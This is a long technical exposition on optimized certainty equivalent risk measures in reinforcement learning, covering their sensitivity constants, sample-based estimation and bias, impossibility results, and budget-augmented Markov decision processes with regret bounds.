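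They also note that the area between the curves is at most R × k, so a measure with slope constant L has a constant of RL for the vertical gap. This constant is exact for CVaR but loose for curved utilities. For the entropic measure with a = 1 and R = 10, it is 220,265, ten times the direct result.

Some risk measures have no finite constant for any of these distances between distributions. Under Value at Risk at level 50%, the fair coin is worth 1, but if the chance of tails rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the coin's value drops to 0. Spectral risk measures have finite constants, although most of these measures are not OCEs. Their slope constant is the largest weight they put on any part of the distribution. For the equal-weight average of CVaR at 0.25 and at 0.75, this constant is 0.5/0.25 + 0.5/0.75 ≈ 2.67.

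### The constants for the common measures

Substituting t = −R into each utility function and its slope gives the formulas. The numbers below use τ = 0.1 for both CVaR rows, κ₁ = 0.4 (so κ₂ = 6.4), a = 1 and c = 1.

| Measure | Slope constant | R = 1 | R = 10 | Probability constant | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | R | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR | 1/τ | 10 | 10 | R/τ | 10 | 100 |
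| Mean-CVaR | κ₂ | 6.4 | 6.4 | κ₂R | 6.4 | 64 |
| Mean-variance | 1 + 2cR | 3 | 21 | R + cR² | 2 | 110 |
| Entropic | e^{aR} | 2.72 | 22,026 | (e^{aR} − 1)/a | 1.72 | 22,025 |

At R = 1, CVaR is the most sensitive measure in the table, and the entropic measure is only somewhat more sensitive than the mean. At R = 10, the entropic measure's probability constant is 220 times that of CVaR. The slope constants of the two measures are equal when R = (1/a) log(1/τ), which is about 2.3 here.

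These comparisons depend on the parameters, and a = 1 means much stronger risk aversion at R = 10 than at R = 1. In their 2022 paper on entropic risk, Liang and Luo recommend choosing a of order 1/H when the total reward over H steps can reach H. The mean of the total grows at most in proportion to H and its variance at most in proportion to H², so a has to shrink like 1/H to keep their contributions to the objective in balance. With a = 0.1 and R = 10, the slope constant is 2.72 and the probability constant is 17.2, compared with 1 and 10 for the mean.

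### Sliding the range and widening it

Adding the same amount c to every reward shifts the range without changing its width. The OCEs of X and Y both rise by c and the distance between the two distributions stays the same, so the Lipschitz constants don't change. In the proofs, m dropped out because the budget b shifts with the rewards.

Raw expected utility has no budget to re-centre the gamble, so its sensitivity depends on where the range lies. Its slope constant on the interval from m to m + R is u′(m). For exponential utility,

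E[u(X + c)] − E[u(Y + c)] = e^{−ac} × (E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]).

With a = 1, shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−10, −9] multiplies the Lipschitz constants of raw exponential utility by 22,026, and shifting them to [10, 11] divides the constants by the same number. The entropic measure ranks gambles identically, but its constants are the same for all three ranges.

On the interval from 0 to R, raw expected utility looks insensitive to changes in the distribution. Liang and Luo (2022) prove that the average of e^{−aX} has a Lipschitz constant of 1 − e^{−aR} with respect to the largest vertical gap between distribution functions. Dividing by a gives the constant for expected u, which is just under 1 when a = 1 and R = 10. The entropic measure's constant at the same values is 22,025, which is larger by a factor of exactly e^{aR}.

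The small constant does not make the problem easier, because taking the logarithm to get back to units of reward multiplies errors by up to e^{aR}. Raw utility is still convenient in proofs because it is linear in the probabilities, and an immediate reward r only multiplies the average exponential by e^{−ar}, a property the paper uses in its regret analysis.

Doubling the range R doubles the probability constant of the mean and of CVaR, and nearly quadruples that of mean-variance once cR is large. For the entropic measure, doubling R from 10 to 20 raises the constant from about 22,000 to about 485 million. In a decision process, the range of the total reward usually grows with the horizon, so guarantees of this kind are weak when a long horizon is combined with strong exponential risk aversion.

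Since only the width of the range matters, knowing more about the rewards can make the constant much smaller. Suppose values can generally be anywhere from 0 to 10, but the agent knows that the values of all possible next states lie between 8 and 10. Then R is 2 for this decision, and the entropic probability constant at a = 1 is 6.4 instead of 22,025.

### Which gambles reach the constants

A worst-case constant may be reached only by gambles that never occur, so it matters which gambles reach it. A gamble that pays 0 with probability q and 10 otherwise is at total variation distance q from a sure 10. The table shows how far below 10 each measure values this gamble, divided by q, with the same parameters as before.

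| Probability of failure q | Mean | CVaR | Mean-variance | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 21,786 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 11,639 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 109 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| Probability constant | 10 | 100 | 110 | 22,025 |

For the entropic measure, the loss in value is (1/a) log(1 + q(e^{aR} − 1)). For very small q this is nearly q(e^{aR} − 1)/a, so the ratio approaches the constant as the failure becomes rarer, and no smaller constant would be valid. The slope constant is also sharp. At q = 0.000001, the agent behaves as if the failure had a probability of about 2.2%, so a small increase in the payoff on failure changes the value by about 21,550 times the Wasserstein distance, close to the limit of 22,026.

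CVaR reaches its constant exactly, and does so for every failure probability up to τ. Mortensen and Talebi prove a general condition of which this is a special case. The best budget is the full payoff R, and the value is R − q|u(−R)|, whenever

q ≤ (1 − u′(0)) / (u′(−R) − u′(0)),

where the slopes are those on the right-hand side of each point. For two-slope utilities, the threshold is the level τ of the CVaR part. A smooth u has slope 1 at 0, so the threshold is zero. This is why the entropic and mean-variance columns only approach their constants.

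The risk-averse measures are far less sensitive to the probabilities in more ordinary gambles. Suppose the reward is 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the chance of 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The mean falls by 0.1, a rate of 10 per unit of probability. The entropic value falls from 0.693 to 0.673, a rate of about 2, compared with its Lipschitz constant of 22,025. The mean-variance OCE changes at a rate of about 1, and CVaR does not change because the worst tenth of outcomes was already all zero. For this gamble, all three risk-averse measures are less sensitive to the probabilities than the mean is.

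The difference comes from the best budget, b. For a reward that pays R or 0, the OCE changes with the probability of R at the rate u(R − b) − u(−b). When failure is rare, b is close to R, and the bad outcome lies far down the steep part of u. When failure is common, b is close to 0, and both outcomes lie where u is fairly flat or near its zero point. For the entropic measure, b equals the value, so the rate is approximately e^{ab}/a when the good outcome is far above b. Sensitivity is therefore greatest for gambles that have a high value but also much worse possible outcomes.

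Many safety problems fit this description. Designers want to use a risk measure to evaluate policies that almost always do well but can fail catastrophically, and the values of these policies are the hardest to estimate accurately.

The sensitivity also reflects the agent's preferences, since an agent that cares a lot about rare disasters has to be sensitive to their probabilities. An agent with a = 1 gives up 0.022 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10, which is roughly 2,200 times the average loss. If the true chance is two in a million, it should give up nearly twice as much. At a = 0.1 the constant is only 17.2, so the agent never gives up more than 1.72 times the average loss to avoid the same disaster. Choosing a of order 1/H removes the exponential constant by removing most of the agent's concern about rare events.

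For a risk-seeking entropic measure, the constant has the same form with |a| in place of a, and a rare, large reward attains it. Liang and Luo also list the constants u(R) and u′(R) for convex utilities in general, but these are less useful because the maximization over b generally has no finite solution when u is convex.

### When no finite constant exists

The formulas require u(−R) to be finite. For the worst-case measure, u is −∞ at every negative point, so both constants are infinite for every R above 0. This matches the jump in the previous section, where a one-in-a-million chance of tails lowered a coin's value from 1 to 0.

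Other utilities have finite constants up to some width. With u(t) = log(1 + t), the slope constant is 1/(1 − R) and the probability constant is −log(1 − R) for R < 1. At R = 0.5 they are 2 and 0.69, and at R = 0.9 they are 10 and 2.3. At R = 1 the OCE is still continuous in the probabilities, but it is not Lipschitz in them.

When R > 1, the OCE can jump. A certain reward of 10 has value 10. If the reward fails with any positive probability q, the budget b must stay below 1, because failure leaves a remainder of −b and u is −∞ at −1 and below. As q approaches zero, the value therefore tends to 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.30 instead of 10. Mortensen and Talebi's impossibility result relies on a jump of this kind.

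Every coherent risk measure is Lipschitz when distance is measured by the largest change in any outcome. Liang and Luo describe Lipschitz risk measures as a class that includes every coherent one, but this is false for the distances between distributions that their algorithms rely on. For example, the worst outcome is a coherent measure and is finite for bounded rewards, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant for those distances.

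### How the constants combine in a decision process

Suppose two Markov decision processes, one real and one estimated, have the same rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities, by at most v in total variation. For a fixed policy and a recursive OCE with discount factor γ, let D be the largest difference between the two values of any state.

At a single step, the estimated process goes wrong in two ways. The values of the next states are off by at most D, which moves the OCE by at most D. The probabilities are off by v, which moves it by at most v|u(−R)|, where R = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible range of values. Discounting multiplies the sum by γ, so

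D ≤ γ(D + v|u(−R)|), and therefore D ≤ γ v|u(−R)| / (1 − γ).

Errors in the values pass through each step with a factor of 1, so their total grows only by a factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If the factor were the slope constant instead, it would compound from step to step. Mortensen and Talebi prove a sharper form of this result that keeps the actual change in E[u(V − b)] at the worst b, where V is the value of the next state. The simpler version replaces that change with its upper bound.

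With γ = 0.9 and v = 0.001, the range is 10 and γ/(1 − γ) is 9. The limits on D are 0.09 for the mean, 0.9 for CVaR at τ = 0.1, and 0.99 for mean-variance with c = 1. The limit for the entropic measure with a = 1 is 198, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 10. The real error could still be small if the process has no rare and very bad transitions.

### The constants in the learning papers

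The learning papers use the same two quantities under different names and for different ranges. Wang and colleagues take the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and define V_u^max as the largest value of |u| between −1 and 1. For a normalised concave u, |u(−t)| ≥ t ≥ u(t) for every positive t, so the largest value is at −1 and V_u^max is the probability constant at R = 1.

Scaling the total reward to the unit interval makes the horizon's effect less visible but does not remove it. Suppose the total can reach 10 and the agent has a = 1. If rewards are divided by 10, a must rise to 10 to keep the same preferences. V_u^max is then (e^{10} − 1)/10 ≈ 2,203, and converting back to the original units multiplies it by 10, which gives 22,025 again.

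*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* keeps total rewards between 0 and H and assumes that u has a finite Lipschitz constant L_u between −H and H. It gives L_u as 1 for the mean, 1/τ for CVaR, e^{aH} for the entropic measure and 1 + 2cH for mean-variance. These are the slope constants at R = H. Every concave u that is finite everywhere satisfies the assumption, although the paper presents it as an extra regularity condition. The assumption excludes only utilities that reach −∞ between −H and H.

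The paper also uses L_u to bound |u| by H L_u and the range of u by 2H L_u. For CVaR, H L_u equals the probability constant. For the entropic measure with a = 1 and H = 10, 2H L_u is about 440,500, while the utility of the remainder at any fixed b varies by at most 22,025. A guarantee stated in terms of H L_u can therefore overstate the difficulty of exponential utility by a factor that grows with aH.

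In Mortensen and Talebi, the main constant is |u(−1/(1 − γ))|, the probability constant for discounted rewards. Their proof allows the utility to vary over an interval twice that wide, which is wider than necessary at a fixed b and quadruples the number of samples. The slope constant enters their bounds only inside a logarithm. It appears because the proof uses a finite grid of budgets, and the slope of u determines how fine the grid must be.

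Restricting b to a grid causes little error when an agent computes an OCE from known probabilities. The expression b + E[u(X − b)] never rises faster than b, because u never decreases. Rounding the best b down to the nearest grid point therefore loses at most the grid spacing, for any u. Rounding up can lose up to u′(−R) − 1 times the spacing, which is nine times the spacing for CVaR at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times for the entropic measure with aR = 10.

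Liang and Luo use both constants at every step of an episode, with R equal to the largest reward still obtainable. The probability constant scales the bonus that their algorithm adds to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The summary table in their main text lists this constant as u(−R), which is negative; the appendix has the correct −u(−R). Their regret bound contains the product of the slope constants over the steps. Xu and colleagues obtain a smaller factor for OCEs, which a later section compares with this product.

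## Estimating the objective from samples

An agent that does not know the distribution of its reward can compute an OCE from n observed rewards X₁, …, X_n. The usual method treats the sample as the whole distribution, with probability 1/n on each observation:

OCE_n = sup over b of ( b + (1/n) Σ u(X_i − b) ).

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. The results in this section assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

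### Choosing b, then averaging

Hamm, Salfeld and Weber (2013), in *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, first find the best b, then average the utility of the remainders at that b. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, find b by bisection. The best b for the sample is the one at which the slopes u′(X_i − b) average 1. This average never falls as b rises, so the algorithm starts with an interval that contains the solution and repeatedly keeps the half in which the average crosses 1. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of width 1 to about a millionth. The entropic measure needs no search because its b has a formula, and for CVaR a quantile of the sample works as b.

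Suppose ten flips of the coin that pays 1 or 0 give six heads, and u(t) = log(1 + t). The best b for this sample is 0.368 and the estimate is 0.478, against a true OCE of 0.387. If the agent had known the true best b, 0.293, its estimate would still have been 0.475, so nearly all of the error comes from the one extra head. The function b + E[u(X − b)] is flat near its maximum, so a small error in b changes its value very little. For smooth utilities, *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* (Ghosh, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2024) bounds the total error by the noise in the average utility at the true b plus a multiple of the squared error in b.

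If rewards arrive one at a time, the agent can adjust b after each one by adding a small step size times 1 − u′(X − b). For CVaR at τ = 0.05, a reward above b raises b by one step and a reward below b lowers it by 19 steps, so b settles where 5% of rewards fall below it. Hamm and colleagues tested this on standard normal rewards, whose 5% quantile is −1.645, with 10,000 runs for each setting. After 100 rewards the average b was −1.84 or −2.26, depending on how fast the steps shrank. After 30,000 it was −1.648 or −1.645. Every run started within 5 of the true quantile, which is unknown in practice. Ghosh and colleagues average b over all the steps and prove that the squared error of this average shrinks like 1/n. Their final estimate of the OCE needs a second pass over the data to average the utilities at the averaged b.

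The procedure can fail when rewards have heavy tails. Hamm and colleagues also used a quartic utility, 1 − (t − 1)⁴ up to t = 1 and flat beyond, with two reward distributions of equal mean and variance. The OCE was −1.65 for a normal distribution and −5.93 for a Student t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and the algorithm did badly on the t-distribution. Its convergence theorem requires u′(X − b) to have finite variance. Here u′ is cubic below t = 1, so the variance depends on the sixth moment of the reward, but this t-distribution has finite moments only below the fifth.

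### The direction of the bias

On average, the plug-in estimate makes a gamble look safer than it is. For rewards, the estimate is too high on average. The sample average at the true best b is an unbiased estimate of the OCE, but the plug-in estimate uses the b that maximizes the sample average, so it is at least as high on every sample. For losses, where the OCE is a minimum over b, the same argument makes the estimate too low, as Lee, Park and Shin (2020) point out in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*.

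Under the entropic measure at a = 1, the coin is worth 0.380. An estimate from a single flip is whatever the flip paid, so it averages 0.5, the mean. An estimate from two flips is 0, 0.380 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and averages 0.440. Averaging the estimates from a thousand such pairs therefore gives a value close to 0.440 instead of 0.380. This matters for training methods that compute a risk measure separately on each small batch of data.

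The bias is usually harmless in one large sample. For the coin, it is about 0.107/n and the typical random error is about 0.46/√n, so at n = 100 they are about 0.001 and 0.046. An agent that prefers to underestimate can choose b using half of the data, then compute the average with that b on the other half. Because b is independent of the second half, the estimate is too low on average. With one flip in each half, its expected value is 0.228.

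The bias is more serious when rare outcomes dominate the average. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) reports that the plug-in estimate can be well below the true entropic risk even in large samples, especially at high risk aversion. One of its tests uses a gamma-distributed loss L with mean 2.4 and E[e^{aL}] = (1 − 0.24a)^{−10}. At a = 2 the true entropic risk is 3.27, and the largest 1.1% of losses contribute half of the average of e^{aL}. A sample of 100 has a one-in-three chance of containing none of these losses, in which case the estimate is typically about 0.34 too low.

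A common remedy, the bootstrap, fits a distribution to the data, draws new samples from it to measure the bias, and corrects for that bias. The paper finds that this fails with an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. It proposes two other fits, one that matches the distribution of the risk estimate and one that uses a separate component for the tail.

### How many samples a given accuracy takes

Suppose the rewards lie in an interval of width R. As the previous section showed, an OCE changes by at most |u(−R)| times the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the gap between the true distribution and a sample of size n exceeds t with probability at most 2e^{−2nt²}. The error is therefore at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

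n ≥ |u(−R)|² log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This covers every b at once, so it does not matter that the agent picks b from the same data.

Lee and colleagues' bound uses the slope constant u′(−R) instead. For a single reward distribution, it limits the error to u′(−R) R (2 + √log(2/δ))/√n. The table shows how many samples each bound requires to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability when rewards lie between 0 and 10.

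| Measure | Samples, range of u | Samples, slope of u |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18,400 | 154,000 |
| Entropic, a = 0.1 | 54,500 | 1.1 million |
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 1.8 million | 15 million |
| Mean-variance, c = 1 | 2.2 million | 68 million |
| Entropic, a = 1 | 89 billion | 75 trillion |

These counts are sufficient for every reward distribution in the range, and most distributions need far fewer samples. In a large sample, the estimation error is close to the sampling error in the average of u(X − b) at the true b, so the variance of u(X − b) determines how many samples are needed. If the reward is 10 or 0 with equal chance, the entropic measure at a = 1 needs about 380 samples. For the same gamble, the CVaR estimate at τ = 0.1 is exact once at least a tenth of the sample is zeros. If the chance of 0 is 5%, CVaR needs about 182,000 samples.

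Even the worst case requires far fewer samples than the table suggests. For CVaR, X falls below the best b with probability at most τ, so the variance of u(X − b) is at most R²/τ, whereas the first bound uses R²/τ². For the entropic measure, the estimate depends only on the sample average of e^{−aX}, and an error of ε in the value corresponds to a relative error of roughly aε in that average. The variance of e^{−aX}, divided by the square of its mean, is at most e^{aR}/4. By Chebyshev's inequality, about 12 million samples are then enough for any reward between 0 and 10 at a = 1. The general bounds are much larger because they square e^{aR}.

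The number of samples needed does grow exponentially. The hardest reward to estimate under this measure is 10 with a one in 22,000 chance of failure. To estimate its value to within 0.1, the agent must see about 96 failures, which takes roughly 2.1 million samples.

### Rewards without a limit

The vertical gap gives no useful bound for unbounded rewards, because |u(−R)| grows without limit as R does. *A Wasserstein Distance Approach for Concentration of Empirical Risk Estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. If the slope of u never exceeds L, the slope bound from the previous section limits the plug-in error to L times the distance between the sample and the true distribution. Known results on how fast this distance shrinks as the sample grows therefore give error bounds for CVaR and every other OCE whose u has a bounded slope.

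How fast the estimate converges depends on the tails of the reward distribution. If the average of |X|^β is finite for some β above 1, Prashanth and Bhat show that the expected error shrinks at least as fast as n^{−1/2} when β ≥ 2 and n^{−(1 − 1/β)} when β < 2. At β = 1.5 the guaranteed rate is n^{−1/3}, so ten times the precision can take a thousand times the data. For sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, large errors are also exponentially unlikely. Because the bounds are general, their constants are large. With scale parameter 1, an error of 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, their explicit bound requires 31 million samples to estimate the mean, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740.

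Requiring the utility to have a bounded slope excludes exponential and quadratic utilities. Ghosh and colleagues instead require that its curvature be neither too large nor too small anywhere. For sub-Gaussian rewards, they prove that the probability of an error above ε falls exponentially in nε² when ε is small and in nε when ε is large, where n is the number of samples. The rate is slower for large ε because the utility grows roughly as the square of the reward, and the square of a normal variable has a heavier tail than the variable itself.

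No standard OCE satisfies these conditions on the whole real line, because curvature bounded away from zero eventually makes the slope of u negative. The plain quadratic utility, which the paper's simulations use, does satisfy them. With bounded rewards, the conditions have to hold only between −R and R, and the exponential utility qualifies. But its largest curvature there is e^{2aR} times its smallest, and the sample size in the paper's bound for b grows with the square of this ratio, which is about 55 at aR = 1 and 2 × 10^17 at aR = 10. CVaR fails on any range because its utility is piecewise linear.

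Gupte and colleagues drop the lower limit on curvature and assume only that u′(X − b) has a finite variance σ² at the best b, along with a condition on the tails of X. Their bound on the average squared error is 108(σ² + 1)T²/√n, where T measures the size of X. The bound covers the entropic measure with normal rewards, but it is very loose. At a = 1 with standard normal rewards, it takes more than 2.5 billion samples to guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.1, while the variance of u(X − b) implies that about 170 are enough. The bound also shrinks slowly with n, so halving the root-mean-square error it guarantees takes sixteen times the data instead of the usual four.

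### Learning a predictor

In supervised learning, the uncertain quantity is the loss of a predictor on a random example, and the learner picks the predictor with the lowest plug-in OCE on its training data. This selection makes the plug-in estimate more optimistic, because a predictor can have the lowest estimate by luck. Lee and colleagues therefore bound the error for all predictors in a class simultaneously. Their bound adds twice the Rademacher average of the class inside the bracket of the slope formula above. This average measures how well the predictors in the class can fit random plus and minus signs. The chosen predictor's true OCE is then within twice this bound of the best in the class.

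Despite this result, a steep utility does not always make learning harder. Lee and colleagues also prove that the OCE of a loss exceeds its mean by at most half the slope constant times the standard deviation. The fair coin under CVaR at τ = 0.5 reaches this bound, since the mean and the CVaR are 0.5 apart, the slope is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. They use the bound to derive a guarantee on the average loss of the predictor with the lowest plug-in OCE, in which the slope multiplies only the standard deviation of the best predictor's loss. If some predictor in the class has almost no loss on any example, that term is negligible, and risk-averse training has nearly the same guarantee on average loss as ordinary training.

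They trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images, and compared minimizing each batch's CVaR with minimizing its mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. The second method learned more steadily, and its best CVaR on test data was similar or better. After about 40 passes through the data, minimizing batch CVaR did worse than minimizing the mean loss alone, even when judged by CVaR.

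Gupte and colleagues train with the gradient of the OCE itself, which is the average of the examples' gradients, each weighted by the slope of the utility at that example's remainder. The weights depend on an estimated b, so the gradient is biased. Gupte and colleagues reduce this bias by using larger batches as training goes on. On a heart disease dataset, a small network trained for CVaR had an accuracy of 87.8%, against 85.6% for the same network with the usual loss. The accuracies in that comparison are all multiples of 1/90, so the gain is probably two patients in a test set of 90. The CVaR network's predicted probabilities were much less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.37 against 0.10.

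### Choosing among several options

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward from its own distribution. Ghosh and colleagues study an agent that must identify the arm with the best OCE after a fixed number of trials. They adapt successive rejects, a method that tries all remaining arms equally often, drops the one with the worst estimate, and repeats until one is left. With three arms and 1,203 trials, the agent tries each arm 300 times, drops one, then tries the other two 150 more times each. Their only change to the original method is to replace sample means with plug-in OCEs.

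The probability of naming the wrong arm falls exponentially in the number of trials divided by a measure of difficulty, which depends on the gaps between the arms' OCEs. When the gaps are small, halving them quadruples the difficulty. The constant in the exponent depends on the true b, which is unknown. This algorithm never uses the constant, but algorithms that add a confidence margin to each estimate would need it to compute the margin, so they can't be used here.

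### When no number of samples is enough

All these guarantees fail if u is minus infinity somewhere. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no algorithm can then learn the OCE to a given accuracy from a number of samples fixed in advance, unless the OCE is the mean. Their proof uses a small decision process equivalent to a coin flip.

Suppose heads pays R and tails pays 0. If the coin always lands on heads, it is worth R under every OCE. Now let the probability of heads be p, slightly below 1. Let ξ be the largest shortfall at which u is still finite, or the limit of such shortfalls. The budget b can't exceed ξ, since tails would leave a remainder at which u is minus infinity. Because u has slope at most 1 for positive amounts, the value of the coin is at most ξ + u(R − ξ). The difference between the two coins is therefore at least

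R − ξ − u(R − ξ),

however close p is to 1. For the worst-case measure ξ = 0 and u is zero for positive amounts, so the difference is all of R. For u(t) = log(1 + t) at R = 10, it is at least 6.70, the drop from 10 to 3.30 that the previous section described.

Suppose an algorithm uses N flips and, on the coin that always lands on heads, its error is less than half of this difference with probability at least 95%. After N heads in a row, it must then report a value close to R at least 95% of the time. But the other coin also gives N heads in a row with probability p^N, and for that coin the report is wrong. With a million flips and a tails probability of one in a hundred million, p^N is 0.99, so the algorithm is wrong on that coin at least 94% of the time. More flips do not solve the problem, since for any N, a p close enough to 1 has the same effect.

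The same coin also prevents an agent from reliably choosing well, even without having to estimate the objective. Under the logarithmic utility with R = 10, a coin that never fails is better than a sure 5, but one that almost never fails is worse. However many heads in a row the agent sees, it cannot be certain which coin it has. Mortensen and Talebi prove the corresponding result for policies, and add that the construction also works when the agent applies the OCE once to its total reward.

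If u(t) = t for all t ≥ 0, the OCE equals the mean, whatever u does below zero. Setting b at or below the worst outcome makes X − b nonnegative, so b + E[u(X − b)] = E[X]. No other b can give a higher value because no OCE exceeds the mean.

The theorem also requires rewards with a wide enough range. If they lie in an interval of width 0.5, the logarithmic utility has a finite probability constant, and the sample-size formula applies. A known lower bound on the outcome probabilities can also help. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 samples include the worst one with probability 95%, and the smallest observed reward is then exactly the worst-case value. The data alone cannot establish this bound, because an outcome that has never occurred may be impossible or just rare.

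## Agents that measure the risk of their total reward

In a Markov decision process, the agent's choices affect the distribution of its total reward Z. Under the static objective, the agent looks for the policy whose Z has the largest OCE. This is harder than maximizing the mean, even when the agent knows all the probabilities, because the best policy may have to take past rewards into account.

### Why past rewards matter

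Wang and colleagues use a two-step process to demonstrate the problem. At the first step, every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to the same second state. There the agent chooses between a risky action, which gives 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and a safe action, which gives 0.5. The objective is CVaR at level 0.25, the mean of the worst quarter of total rewards.

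| Second action | Totals and their probabilities | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 1.625 | 0.5 |
| Always safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 1 | 0.5 (1/2), 1 (1/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 1.3125 | 0.5 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 1.3125 | 0.75 |

A memoryless policy, which the papers call Markovian, chooses actions from the current state alone, so it must treat both first rewards alike and reaches 0.5 at most. The best policy takes the risky action after a 0, because the safe action would leave the total at 0.5 for certain, while the risky one raises it to 1.5 three times out of four. After a 1, the best policy takes the safe action, which guarantees a total of 1.5. The risky action would leave the total at 1 a quarter of the time, and its chance of reaching 2.5 doesn't help because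 the objective counts only the worst quarter of outcomes.

Randomizing does not help a memoryless agent. If it takes the risky action with probability 2/3, its CVaR falls to 1/3. The OCE of a random choice between two gambles is at most the average of their OCEs, so mixing the two memoryless policies cannot beat the better one.

Many practical risk-sensitive algorithms learn the distribution of future rewards and, at each step, take the action whose future has the best risk measure. In the second state, the risky action has a CVaR of 0 and the safe one 0.5, so such an agent always takes the safe action and also ends up with a CVaR of 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that these algorithms fail to converge in some processes because they aren't based on a Bellman equation. An agent needs no memory to optimize the mean or the entropic measure, as the next section explains.

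### Adding the budget to the state

An agent could condition its actions on its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. To optimize an OCE of its total reward, the agent needs to track only one extra number. The construction has five steps.

1. Swap the two maximizations. The best OCE is the maximum over policies of the maximum over b of b + E[u(Z − b)]. The order of two maximizations does not matter, so the agent can fix b and look for the policy with the highest E[u(Z − b)], then compare the results for different b.
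2. Add the budget b to the state, so that the agent sees the pair (s, b).
3. After each reward r, replace b by b − r.
4. Pay nothing until the last step, then pay u(r − b), where r is the last reward and b is the budget at that point. Because the agent has subtracted all earlier rewards, this payment equals u(Z − b₁), where b₁ is the starting budget.
5. Solve this as an ordinary risk-neutral problem for every starting budget, and start from the b₁ with the largest b₁ + V(b₁), where V(b₁) is the best average payment from that budget.

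With b fixed, the agent maximizes the expected value of a reward that depends only on the final state, budget and action. Standard theory guarantees an optimal policy for this problem that is deterministic and memoryless in the pair (s, b). This policy's OCE is at least b₁ + V(b₁), the highest OCE any policy can reach, so the policy is also optimal for the original problem. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the construction for CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extended it to every OCE.

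In the two-step example, the agent receives a final penalty of 4 times the amount by which the last reward falls short of the remaining budget. In the second state, the safe action is better if the remaining budget is between 0 and 2/3, and the risky action is better if it is above 2/3. If the budget is 0 or below, neither action can fall short.

| Starting budget b₁ | Budget after a 0, best action, payment | Budget after a 1, best action, payment | b₁ + V(b₁) |
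|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, safe, 0 | −0.5, either, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, risky, −1 | 0, either, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, risky, −1.5 | 0.5, safe, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2, risky, −3.5 | 1, risky, −1 | −0.25 |

The best starting budget is 1.5, and from there the agent follows the policy in the first table that reaches 0.75. The budget acts as a target for the total reward, and the remaining budget is what the agent still has to earn to meet it.

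For a fixed policy, b + E[u(Z − b)] is concave in b, but it may not be when the policy changes with b. In the example, b₁ + V(b₁) peaks at 0.5 when b₁ = 0.5, falls to 1/3 at b₁ = 2/3, and then rises to 0.75 at b₁ = 1.5. A search that starts from a low budget and only moves uphill would stop at the first peak and miss the higher value at 1.5. Wang and colleagues therefore search a grid of budgets, rounding the rewards to the same grid. A finer grid requires more computation because the agent has to solve for every state at every budget level.

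### Regret when the probabilities are unknown

Adding the budget to the state creates no new transition probabilities to learn, because the agent sees each reward and subtracts it from the budget. Wang and colleagues can therefore reuse existing risk-neutral learning algorithms as components.

Their first method uses optimistic algorithms, which overestimate the value of actions they have rarely tried and so explore them. In each episode, such an algorithm supplies an estimate V̂(b) of the best value from every starting budget. The agent starts from the budget b̂ that maximizes b + V̂(b), follows the algorithm's policy and learns from the outcome. If V̂ is never too low, the regret bound follows from two inequalities:

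- The best OCE is at most b̂ + V̂(b̂), because b̂ maximizes an overestimate.
- The OCE of the policy that the agent runs is at least b̂ plus the true value of that policy from b̂.

The gap between the best OCE and the agent's OCE is therefore at most the gap between V̂ and the true value of the policy. Risk-neutral theory already bounds the sum of these gaps. With S states, A actions, a horizon of H and total rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after K episodes is at most about

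V_u^max × √(SAHK),

up to constants and logarithms. V_u^max is the probability constant for total rewards between 0 and 1, and it enters because the payment u(r − b) in the augmented problem can be that large.

The bound on average regret per episode shrinks like V_u^max/√K, so the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of V_u^max. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound reaches 0.1 after 50,000 episodes for the mean, 5 million for CVaR at 0.1 (where V_u^max = 10), about 150,000 for exponential utility with a = 1, and about 240 billion with a = 10. As with plain estimation, these are worst-case guarantees. For CVaR, a version of the argument that tracks the variance of the payment matches the known lower bound on regret.

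The same reduction covers problems with too many states to list. In one example, the agent controls only a small hidden part of the state, while another part of any size changes on its own, like the background in a video. Wang and colleagues prove the first risk-sensitive bound for such processes. The bound depends on the size of the controlled part and requires the total reward to take finitely many values, as in a sepsis treatment problem where the reward is the patient's status at discharge. The component algorithm for this case, unlike the one for small state spaces, is too slow to run at scale.

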